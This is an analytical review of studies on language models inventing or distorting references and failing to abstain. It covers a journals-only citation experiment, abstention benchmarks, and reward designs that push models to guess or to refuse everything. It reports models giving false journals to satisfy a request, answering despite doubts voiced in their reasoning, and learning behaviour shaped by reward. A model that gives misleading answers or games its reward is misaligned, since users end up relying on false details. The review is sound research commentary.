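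According to Niimi, without reasoning the models kept to the facts and broke the journal-only rule instead. That is only partly true of GPT-5.2. Without reasoning, 110 of its 250 records (44 per cent) were invented or had wrong details, compared with 84 (34 per cent) with reasoning. There were only 12 distortions and 31 journal articles, so at least 47 of the 90 records that scored 1 must be violations. At least a quarter of GPT-5.2's 187 violations therefore also contained errors of detail.

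The scores and error classes together also limit how many records could be accurately described journal articles, which are what users most want. With reasoning, 166 of GPT-5.2's records had accurate details. At most 33 of these can be violations, and distortions never score 2, so at least 133 were accurate journal articles. Without reasoning there were at most 31, so the number rose more than fourfold. For Gemini, the same calculation gives at most 53 without reasoning and at least 58 with it, so its gain may be as small as five records. Many of its additional journal articles may have had wrong volumes, pages or authors.

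### Citation counts and stored references

Niimi argues that papers as widely cited as Autoformer should be in a model's weights word for word, so GPT-5.2 and Gemini distorted facts they knew. This argument rests on an earlier experiment, in which Niimi (2025, *Hallucinate or Memorize?*) asked GPT-4.1, a model without built-in reasoning, for five recent academic papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Nineteen of the 100 papers did not exist. The average scores imply that, of the other 81 references, about 17 were completely correct and about 64 had some wrong details.

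For the 81 real papers, Niimi measured how similar the generated reference was to the true one, using a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. A score of 1 means a near-perfect match. The fitted line was

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations),

which gives about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations and 0.94 for one with 10,000. The correlation was 0.75. A second, S-shaped curve put the start of memorisation at about 90 citations, and references to papers with more than about 1,250 were mostly close to word for word.

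This upper threshold is only the lowest citation count in the cluster of near-perfect references, and there are exceptions above it. The paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation had 12,218 citations and appeared at NeurIPS in 2020, but GPT-4.1 placed it in a journal, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, in 2023. The model made the opposite mistake with *Switch Transformers*, reporting it as a NeurIPS paper when the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* had published it.

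GPT-4.1 therefore assigned a famous conference paper to a journal without reasoning or a journals-only rule, although the entry template had a field called "journal". So a wrong venue for a well-known paper does not prove that the model knew the right one. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025), an earlier write-up of the same records, also found that GPT-4.1's accuracy was high on image-related topics and low on newer language-model techniques.

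Venues are also a weak point because journal names, volumes and page numbers seldom appear outside reference lists, while titles and first authors turn up in many kinds of text. *Hallucinate or Memorize?* proposes this as the reason models get titles right more often. In the related work that *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews, the title is also the most accurate field, and volume and page numbers are unreliable in every model. A journals-only rule therefore makes the answer depend on a part of the reference that models store poorly.

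### From a trade-off to a fundamental limit

Niimi takes the agreement between the two models as a sign of "a fundamental limitation of reasoning". The experiment shows only that reasoning increased distortions under one prompt.

The constraint was hard to meet but not impossible, although Niimi describes it as one that the models' knowledge could not satisfy. GPT-5.2 found more than six journal articles per topic when it reasoned. Some topics even have well-cited journal articles. *Switch Transformers*, with 3,143 citations, covers mixture-of-experts models, one of the 25 topics. An IEEE journal published a survey of self-supervised learning, another of the topics, that has 2,613 citations. It is unknown whether the models had never stored the missing articles or only failed to recall them.

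The prompt also demanded ten complete entries and nothing else, which left a model no honest way to return less. The 2025 prompt had told GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if it was unsure. Conference papers often have no issue number, so the rule about fields pushes a model towards inventing one whether it reasons or not. The models could express doubt only through the confidence figure, and Niimi reports no results for it. If they gave the false Autoformer entry a confidence of 20 and the accurate entries 95, a user would have had some warning.

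It is also unclear whether the models changed venues they could recall correctly. A model could produce the same entries by considering many papers and dropping those it recalls as conference papers. Every conference paper it wrongly recalls as a journal article would stay in the list.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave a false journal to 7 of the 167 conference papers it listed, or about 4 per cent. If that rate holds for all conference papers, the model would have to consider about 550 of them, or 22 per topic, for filtering alone to produce the 23 false journals it gave with reasoning. For Gemini the figure is about 350, or 14 per topic. Those are long searches for one answer, but the models probably misremember less famous papers more often, so shorter searches might be enough. Filtering could therefore explain some of the distortions, and perhaps most.

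The chain-of-thought might settle this. If a model identified Autoformer as a NeurIPS paper in its reasoning and then listed it under a journal, it would be changing a fact it had recalled. Niimi does not analyse the reasoning. The students' citation counts would also help show whether reasoning led the models to less famous papers, but Niimi does not compare them between settings.

The significance tests also have a weakness, because they treat the 250 records at each setting as independent when they come from 25 lists of ten. A topic with few journal articles affects all ten entries in its list. If entries in the same list had a correlation of only 0.1, the variance of each percentage would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what the tests assume. The p-value, the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance, would then be about 0.07 for GPT-5.2's rise in distortions and 0.10 for Gemini's,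 both above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Comparing the settings topic by topic could restore some precision, but Niimi gives no results by topic. The rise is still more likely real than not, because distortions rose in both models. The fall in violations would be significant even if all ten entries in every list were right or wrong together.

Niimi also argues that agreement between models from different companies rules out explanations specific to one of them. But both models answered the same prompt, which may explain why they agreed. Niimi did not test the models without the journals-only rule, which would have shown how often they put papers in the wrong venue when any venue is allowed.

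Niimi acknowledges several of these limits: the study covers one field and two model families, uses a deliberately strict constraint and does not examine the reasoning. The practical advice does not depend on the claim of a fundamental limit. Niimi recommends telling models explicitly that they may say they don't know, or giving them a fallback output for requests they cannot meet. Niimi also recommends that developers show users the reasoning, so that users can see where a detail changed. Another useful warning is that searching for the title exposes a fabricated paper at once, but a distorted paper does exist, so a reader who checks only the title will miss the false journal. Niimi gives the example of a legal assistant that presents a real lower-court ruling as a Supreme Court decision because the user asked for binding precedent.

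### The same pressure without reasoning

Niimi posted the study on 4 January 2026. There seems to be no revised version or direct replication, but later studies of invented references test parts of its argument.

A constraint can lead to false references in models that do not reason at length. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, gave four models 144 research questions and asked for a paragraph with references, from memory. One version of the prompt accepted papers from any year, and another set a window of years that always ended in 2025. They searched two scholarly databases for each of the 17,443 references. The share that they could match to a real paper, in per cent, was:

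| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Five references, any year | 38.1 | 23.5 |
| Five references within a window of years | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Eight references for a literature survey | 47.5 | 20.3 |
| Survey, window of years and a ban on claiming access to training documents | 10.6 | 0.5 |

Across the four models, between 0.1 and 2.6 per cent of the references fell outside the window. GPT-4o, a chat model without reasoning, nearly always complied but almost never named a paper that the researchers could verify. In Niimi's experiment, models without reasoning seemed to give accurate answers at the expense of compliance, but GPT-4o's results show that they do not generally do so.

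The kind of constraint probably explains the difference. A model can appear to meet a year limit just by writing a number in the right range, but to give a famous conference paper a journal, it has to write a venue other than the one it has stored with the title. The papers in the window were also recent, so the weights may have held few of them. *GhostCite* (2026), which tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science, reports that the share of invented references rose steadily with publication year, reaching 98.75 per cent for 2025.

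Asking for more references did not do the same damage. Claude Sonnet's share of verified references rose when the prompt asked for eight instead of five, which suggests that it had enough real papers to draw on. Because references in one answer are related, Zhao and colleagues resampled whole questions instead of single references, which gave a 95 per cent interval of 21 to 32 points for Claude's 26-point fall under the year limit. Their automatic labels are less certain, since they matched a hand check on 75 of 100 references. Nearly half of the "unresolved" references in that check were fabricated, so the true fabrication rate is probably higher than the one they report.

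### More effort with a free choice of papers

The closest test of reasoning itself points the other way from Niimi's conclusion. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave this later OpenAI model the title, authors, year, venue and abstract of 1,000 published papers. For each one they asked for 20 relevant references, once at low effort and once at high, with no search tool and no rule about venues. They then looked for every reference in scholarly databases:

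| Share of references | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a real paper | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Possible match | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| No acceptable match | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| Major error in the details | 33.5% | 24.5% |

The share that matched rose in every research field shown, by 1.8 to 12.0 points. The average gain per paper was 6.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.8 to 7.3.

This does not contradict the rise in distortions, because the experiment could not have detected such a rise. Mobini and colleagues count an error as major if the title, authors, year or identifier disagrees with the database record, and they do not compare venues. An entry that listed a NeurIPS paper under an IEEE journal but gave the right year would pass. The low setting also includes some reasoning, so the experiment has no comparison without reasoning.

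The difference between the requests may matter most. GPT-5.5 could cite any 20 relevant papers, including those it had stored best, and Mobini and colleagues suggest that some of the gain may come from a shift towards highly cited or better-indexed work. A journals-only rule in computer science excludes many of those papers. More reasoning could therefore help a model cite papers it has stored well when it can choose freely, but lead it to papers it has stored less well when its choice is restricted. An experiment that varied both the reasoning effort and the journals-only rule would test this.

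Mobini and colleagues also examined the model's reasoning, which Niimi did not, though they had only OpenAI's summaries of it. The median summary grew from 74 words at low effort to 248 at high effort, and expressions of caution and mentions of checking details became more common. Within each effort setting, however, lists with more cautious summaries were no more accurate. At high effort, the average caution score was 3.20 out of 5 for the least accurate lists and 3.18 for those in which every reference matched. In one summary, the model recalled a 2005 paper and wrote that it needed to confirm the paper's credibility, which it had no means of doing. Harder topics may prompt both more caution and more errors, which could hide a benefit of caution in this comparison.

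Models are poor at such checks even with help. *GhostCite* tested whether 13 models could tell which of 100 references were valid, with web search and chain-of-thought switched on. Half were valid, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, but the models averaged 38 per cent.

### Habits from training

Training may also teach a model to cite papers it cannot look up. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares older and newer versions of open models on research-level mathematics without internet access. The newer versions mentioned many more references, so they also gave users more invented ones in every pair of models. The share of references that were invented rose from 10.2 to 20.1 per cent for DeepSeek but fell from 22.2 to 14.7 per cent between two large Qwen models. The paper's explanation, which is a conjecture, is that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing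 sources, and the models keep citing when the tools are gone. If it is right, some invented references come from habits learned in training and not from the reasoning that precedes a particular answer.

Yu and colleagues looked for a matched comparison in which better reasoning makes a model less factual, and did not find one. Niimi's Gemini results come close, because the same model followed the rule more often and described papers less accurately. But following a rule is only one part of reasoning, and the result comes from one run on 25 topics.

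Wrong journals are not rare even when the request does not restrict the venue. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed a reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4 per cent named a nonexistent paper. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3 per cent, and 31.8 per cent of their responses were correct in every field.

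When a response named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.7 per cent when the identifier was missing or wrong. Overall, about 11 per cent of the references to real papers had the wrong journal. Most biomedical papers appear in journals anyway, so these are mostly ordinary errors of detail, and they give an idea of how often models name the wrong journal when they have no rule to satisfy. Author lists were wrong much more often. Even with a working identifier, they were right only 51.7 per cent of the time. When a list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and invented the others.

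When Topaz and colleagues asked for a complete reference, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1 per cent of the requests, saying it could not supply reliable details. Its references were fabricated in 10.2 per cent of all its responses, the lowest rate of any model, and in 21.3 per cent of the responses that gave a reference. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9 per cent of requests, and each of the other 24 models declined fewer than 3 per cent.

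## Noticing that a request cannot be met and saying so

Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of Topaz and colleagues' requests for references, while most other models almost never declined. A model that abstains for a good reason has detected that a constraint is unmet, stated the problem in its chain-of-thought (if it writes one), and stated it again in the answer. The user sees only the answer, so a false entry looks the same whichever step failed.

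Most experiments on these steps use questions with a visible fault, such as a mathematics problem with a number missing. The prompt then contains everything a model needs to find the fault, so reasoning ought to help. The request for ten journal articles is harder, because the model has to judge whether it can recall enough articles.

### Doubt in the reasoning, an answer at the end

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, measured the second and third steps. They removed one necessary number from each of 582 school word problems from GSM8K and counted how often models pointed out the gap instead of answering. The table also gives the average response length in tokens:

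| Model | Abstained when a number was missing | Length, intact problem | Length, number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 212 | 202 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5% | 156 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 246 | 219 |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | 16.0% | 1,896 | 5,024 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 16.5% | 1,226 | 3,246 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 23.7% | 384 | 1,516 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 55.7% | 348 | 838 |

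The fairest comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and s1.1-32B, which is the same model after further training on reasoning text. The abstention rate fell from 44 per cent before that training to 16 per cent after it. Reasoning models do not always do worse, as the result for o1 shows. In one of the more extreme failures, DeepSeek R1 was asked "What is the value of a?" with no further information, reasoned for thousands of tokens and answered 2.

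Fan and colleagues then had GPT-4o check each step of the reasoning for doubt about whether the problem had a solution. It found doubt in DeepSeek R1's reasoning on 95.5 per cent of the faulty problems, on average by the second step, and in s1.1's reasoning on all of them. R1 and s1.1 still answered more than four fifths of these problems.

A model that doubts everything would also score 100 per cent, so the score does not show that the models knew the problems were faulty and answered anyway. s1.1 used about 4 hedging words (perhaps, maybe, might) per thousand tokens on intact problems and 17 on faulty ones, which suggests that the doubt was partly specific to the faulty problems. However, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions produced more false alarms on answerable questions, especially for s1.1, whose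 training encourages it to question itself. Doubt in a chain-of-thought is therefore weaker evidence that a model has detected a problem with the request than an abstention in the answer.

### Signs of detection inside the model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for more direct evidence that models notice when a request cannot be met. They gave five open reasoning models competition-style problems that had been altered to be unsolvable, and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. On the main test set, the models abstained on 17 to 54 per cent of the problems. Otherwise, they either invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

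The researchers interrupted the failed attempts partway and asked for an immediate answer. On more than half of the problems where a model had run out of tokens, it correctly abstained at one or more interruptions. This share was lower where the model had invented information, and it rose with model size. Because a long chain of thought can be interrupted in many places, a single "I don't know" could be a guess. To check, the researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often could. But that request tells the model that the problem is unanswerable, so the result shows only that a model can find the fault when told there is one.

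They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. The probes were less accurate early in the reasoning, but by the end most were more than 80 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50. The activations at that point also reflect what the model has already written, so a probe could be detecting doubts the model had already put into words. The result therefore does not establish that the model detected the fault before writing about it.

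Liu and colleagues' practical test is more persuasive. They monitored the models' activations during reasoning and steered the models towards abstaining when the activations indicated an unsolvable problem. Abstention on such problems rose to between 61 and 78 per cent, while accuracy on solvable problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 percentage points. The activations therefore contained usable information about solvability that the final answers did not reflect. However, in attempts where the models failed to abstain, they gave "I don't know" a lower probability at the interruptions than in attempts where they went on to abstain. "Err knowingly" may therefore be too strong, since a model that suspects a fault but thinks a solution more likely is mistaken about the odds.

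### Beyond mathematics

*AbstentionBench* measures the third step over a much wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and some have no agreed answer. Others leave out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it when the dose is prescribed per kilogram. The main score is the share of these questions on which a model abstains. A small language model grades the responses, and its grades matched human labels 88 per cent of the time.

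Kirichenko and colleagues compared s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek R1 with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained less on every dataset, by 24 per cent on average, even on the kinds of mathematics and science questions they were trained on. When they raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model solved more answerable problems, but its abstention rate stayed level on one set of faulty mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

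Increasing model size did not help either, as Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often on average. A larger model stores more facts, so it should face fewer requests it cannot meet, but this evidence suggests it is no better at recognising the ones that remain. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Training that removes abstention and training that restores it

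Models that share a starting point can differ in more than reasoning, so it helps to follow one model through training. Kirichenko and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. Training the model to imitate good responses, and then to learn from preference data, which marks the better of two responses, raised abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, lowered it.

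In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to finetune four small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30 per cent of unanswerable word problems. Afterwards it abstained on 8 per cent, and the other three models' rates fell to 1 per cent or less.

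They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by o3-mini. On these, only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares training without and with the unanswerable problems. SelfAware is a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are, and the last column averages five sets of solvable mathematics problems:

| Model | Abstained, SelfAware | Abstained, faulty mathematics | Correct, solvable mathematics |
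|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

Training on unanswerable problems lowered accuracy on solvable ones by 2 to 4 points, and the loss grew with the share of unanswerable problems. When they made up half the training set, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from about 55 to 45 per cent. The smallest model hardly learned to abstain when they made up a tenth of the set, but it did learn at 30 per cent.

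The jump on SelfAware does not support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned the limits of their own knowledge. The researchers used only unanswerable questions from SelfAware, and all five of their sets of answerable questions are mathematics, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would get the same scores. The reward also gives nothing for abstaining on a solvable problem, however unlikely the model is to solve it. To maximise its reward, a model should abstain only when a fault in the question is more probable than a correct answer. This teaches a model to say that no Morrison novel has a title beginning with X, but does not reward it for admitting that it never stored a fact.

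### Paying a model to admit ignorance

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, used a reward that covers missing facts as well. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal earns 1, and a wrong answer loses 1. The model earns up to one further point for the share of factual statements in its chain-of-thought that an external source supports, and gains or loses a point for format. On 300 SimpleQA questions, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 changed as follows:

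| | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| After training | 5 | 173 | 122 |

The model gave 61 fewer wrong answers and lost no correct ones. This is a clear improvement for users, but weak evidence that the model can tell what it knows, because refusing a random 61 of the 239 questions it used to answer would have lost about one correct answer. A test is more informative when the model knows more of the answers. On Chinese SimpleQA, averaged over five runs, the other model in the study cut its wrong answers from 57.9 to 28.4 per cent, but its correct answers also fell by more than half, from 7.1 to 3.3 per cent.

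Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from the refusal reward. When Ren and colleagues left out the fact check on the reasoning, the wrong-answer rate on SimpleQA was 60.7 per cent, against 57.7 with it. When they kept that check but penalised a refusal as heavily as a mistake, the rate went back up to 78.7 per cent.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce these results. They tested the model that Ren and colleagues released on 500 SimpleQA questions. Its refusal rate was 10.2 per cent before training and 93 per cent after, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its published accuracy had risen only because the score left out refusals, and two right out of 35 attempts is a higher percentage than nine out of 449.

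Amatya and colleagues calculate that if a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average and refusing earns 1, so refusing scores higher whenever *p* is below two thirds. On questions where *p* is 2 per cent, a model that follows the reward should refuse every time. But the reward alone does not determine how cautious the model becomes. In their own training runs, the same reward led to refusal rates of 97 to 100 per cent in four cases, while the rate stayed near 0.2 per cent with the paper's settings and an initial stage of imitation.

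*KARL* (2026) traces such collapses to the way a common training method compares answers. The method samples several attempts at each question and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. If seven of eight attempts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention scores about 2.6 standard deviations above average, whether its reward is two points higher than a wrong answer's or a hundredth of a point higher. Training therefore always pushes towards abstaining on hard questions, where no attempt is right. Once every attempt abstains, the rewards no longer differ and learning stops. *KARL* proposes training in two stages, first exploring what the model can answer and then adjusting when it abstains.

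Training for factual accuracy can also make a model less likely to decline questions it cannot answer. Amatya and colleagues tested five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which declined 81.2 per cent of 1,000 SimpleQA questions before training. One method, FactGRPO, trains a model to write a long chain-of-thought and rewards supported claims in the answer. After FactGRPO training, the model declined 41.4 per cent of the questions. Correct answers rose from 3.4 to 5.2 per cent and wrong ones from 15.4 to 53.4 per cent, about 21 additional errors for each additional correct answer. Nearly all of the change came from the initial imitation stage, and the researchers ran only a tenth of the published amount of reinforcement learning, so the published version may behave differently.

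None of these rewards suits a request for a list. FactGRPO's reward scores each claim in a reply but gives no credit for admitting ignorance. The rewards that give credit for refusals treat the whole reply as either an answer or a refusal, but the best reply to the journal request is a short list with an admission that it is short. *AbstentionBench* does count such a partial answer as abstaining.

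### Instructions that suffer from reasoning

A model can respect a constraint by complying with it or by admitting that it has not. Niimi's models complied with the journals-only rule far more often when they reasoned, but two studies from 2025 report that models followed other rules less often when they reasoned.

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. One of their two collections, IFEval, has 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. With reasoning, 13 of 14 models obeyed fewer of these rules. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 per cent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 90.6 to 90.2. On the second collection, whose instructions combine several conditions, every model did worse with reasoning.

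The researchers read the cases in which reasoning changed the result. It helped models follow instructions to produce valid JSON (a strict data format) or to use the letter q six times. It hurt when models had to keep to a word limit, write only in lower case or avoid commas, often because they added an explanation nobody had asked for. With rules about capital letters, reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others.

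Models also paid less attention to the words stating the rule when they answered after reasoning. Attention is the weight a model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, attention dropped more in the cases where reasoning led to a violation. This fits the idea that reasoning causes violations by reducing attention to the instruction, but does not prove it.

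In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) attached similar rules to 420 mathematics problems. The best of 23 reasoning models followed every rule in a prompt only 50.7 per cent of the time. Compliance was lower when the reasoning was longer. Hard problems could cause both longer reasoning and lower compliance, so the researchers also made one small model keep reasoning on the same problems by adding the word "Wait". Its compliance fell as they added the word more times. Li and colleagues found no link between compliance and reasoning length, perhaps because most of their models were ordinary chat models that reason only briefly.

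Repeating the rule at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8 to 59.3 per cent, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0 to 63.8 per cent. Distance from the instruction therefore explains some of the violations.

A model can apply the journals-only rule during its reasoning by settling which papers to list and then copying the result, just as it can plan six words containing q. A ban on commas applies to every token of the answer as the model writes it, so planning helps less, and any extra text is another chance to break the ban. The model is also likely to discuss the journals-only rule in its reasoning because the rule is central to the request, while a punctuation rule is incidental to a mathematics problem. If this account is right, reasoning should usually improve compliance with conditions on the items in a list, though some of that compliance may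 be only apparent, as Niimi's false journals show.

Models follow instructions about their own reasoning even less reliably. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested rules such as which language to reason in and how much to write, and each open model followed them in less than a quarter of its reasoning texts. Users therefore can't count on a model to flag every unmet constraint while it reasons, even if they ask it to.

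### Forbidding, allowing and inviting

Niimi's ten-entry prompt in effect forbade abstaining. Shi and colleagues included a sentence in every prompt that allowed it, but after ordinary reinforcement learning the models hardly ever did so. Permission to abstain evidently has little effect on a model whose training has never rewarded abstaining.

Liu and colleagues went further. They told models not to add assumptions and gave them the exact words for declining, but the weakest model still abstained on only 17 per cent of the faulty problems in the main set. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) describing when a model should not answer. It raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant increase in abstention on questions they should have answered.

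Inviting a model to abstain can also make it decline too often, as happened with the two models that declined most questions when Zhao, Hooi and Ng told them to answer only if sure. These experiments used different models and questions, so their rates do not measure the effect of wording alone, but they suggest that describing when to abstain works better than merely permitting it. When asking for a list, it would be sensible to say that a short one is acceptable.

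### Pleasing the user or guessing

A model that lists a false journal for a real paper seems to be complying with the user's request. It may have learned to do this from human ratings that favor complete, compliant answers, or from automatic checkers that sometimes reward a guess but never an abstention. Either kind of training would produce the same false entry.

The training experiments suggest that models fail to abstain more because training rewards guessing than because it teaches them to please users. When Shi and colleagues changed only the mix of problems and which reply earned the reward, the model went from almost never abstaining to abstaining most of the time. Ren and colleagues made a similar change in the opposite direction, and the model went back to guessing. Neither experiment changed what users seemed to want. In Tülu 3, preference learning, the stage most likely to teach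 a model to please, raised abstention on most kinds of question, while the stage with automatic checking lowered it.

The evidence that models try to please the user is weaker. Fan and colleagues noticed that when a question left out a number, reasoning models kept trying to guess what the user meant. But working out what an incomplete question means is reasonable, and it differs from telling the user something agreeable.

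A model may also attempt faulty problems out of habit. Almost every problem in ordinary reinforcement learning has a solution, so a model that suspects a training problem is faulty is nearly always wrong. It could learn to ignore its doubts even if it has no wish to please and does not regard its answer as a guess. That would explain why DeepSeek R1 expresses doubt at the second step and then continues for thousands of tokens.

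Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and short factual questions, where the user has no visible stake in the answer. Trying to please the user could matter more for a request such as Niimi's, which specifies exactly what the user wants. An experiment could separate the explanations by sending the same unmeetable request in three versions, in which the user hopes that ten such articles exist, hopes that none exist, or expresses no hope. If models are trying to please the user, they should abstain most when the user hopes that none exist. If they are guessing for reward, the user's hopes should make little difference, and a stated penalty for each false entry should have a larger effect. The penalty alone is a weaker test, because stating it also reveals what the user would like.

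## Factual errors of released reasoning models

Most experiments on reasoning change one thing, such as the effort setting, and keep the rest of the model the same. Developers and independent testers publish scores for whole products. A new product usually differs from its predecessor in size, training text and rewards for abstaining as well as in how it reasons, so a change in its error rate has many possible causes. But these scores cover the strongest current models, few of which appear in the controlled experiments.

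### OpenAI's questions about people

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two successors to its reasoning model o1. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety document that OpenAI (2025) published with them, compares all three on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about people. The scores, in per cent, were:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: correct | 47 | 59 | 36 |
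| PersonQA: hallucinated | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| PersonQA: remainder | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| SimpleQA: correct | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| SimpleQA: hallucinated | 44 | 51 | 79 |
| SimpleQA: remainder | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The remainder rows are 100 minus the two published scores, and probably consist mostly of abstentions. This assumes both scores are shares of all questions, since the right and wrong answers for o1 on PersonQA add up to only 63. OpenAI describes the tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but the two scores should then add up to 100.

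The doubling of the PersonQA rate from o1 to o3 made headlines. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, doubted that it deserved so much coverage and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test. OpenAI also trained both o1 and o3 to write long chains of thought, so the table doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning, though it is easy to misread that way.

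On PersonQA, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong answers than o1 per 100 questions. OpenAI says o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more false ones, but that the cause needs more research. The results are consistent with that explanation. They also resemble what Zhao, Hooi and Ng found when some models reasoned longer and guessed instead of abstaining, although o3 gained many more correct answers than those models did. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26, so o1 is the better model for someone who weighs errors that heavily.

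OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less world knowledge. That explains its low accuracy, but not why it answered 99 of every 100 SimpleQA questions when only 20 of those answers were right.

Developers' own figures can also change for reasons that outsiders can't check. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the post in which OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2 per cent in the early copies and 2 per cent in a copy from about three hours later. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent, so it went from about three times Astra's rate to nearly five times. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance.

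### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tests different companies' models on the same closed-book knowledge questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program built on a language model wrote them from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. The current version has 3,000 questions. According to the firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers them once, in its own words and without tools.

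The firm publishes a hallucination rate, which it defines as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, whereas the wrong-answer rate divides by all questions. The firm also publishes accuracy and a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each of the three measures can be calculated from the other two.

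The next table combines results from three of the firm's pages: *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The numbers marked "about" and all those in the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
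| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | about 65–79% | 59% | about 12–21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

The range for GPT-6.2 Astra follows from its accuracy rank, which is second to Claude Fable 5.2 and therefore ahead of Opus 5.5.

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59 per cent means that, when it lacked the right answer, it guessed more often than it declined to answer. It still got at least three quarters of its answers right. The two Gemini models declined nearly every time they lacked the right answer, which lowered their accuracy. Carbon gave about 7 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Opus 5.5, and about 12 fewer wrong ones.

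The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 20 ÷ 40, or 50 per cent. If its successor correctly answers 8 of the declined questions and still gets 20 wrong, the rate rises to 20 ÷ 32, or about 63 per cent. This could explain part of the increase from GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was 50 per cent, to GPT-6.2 Astra.

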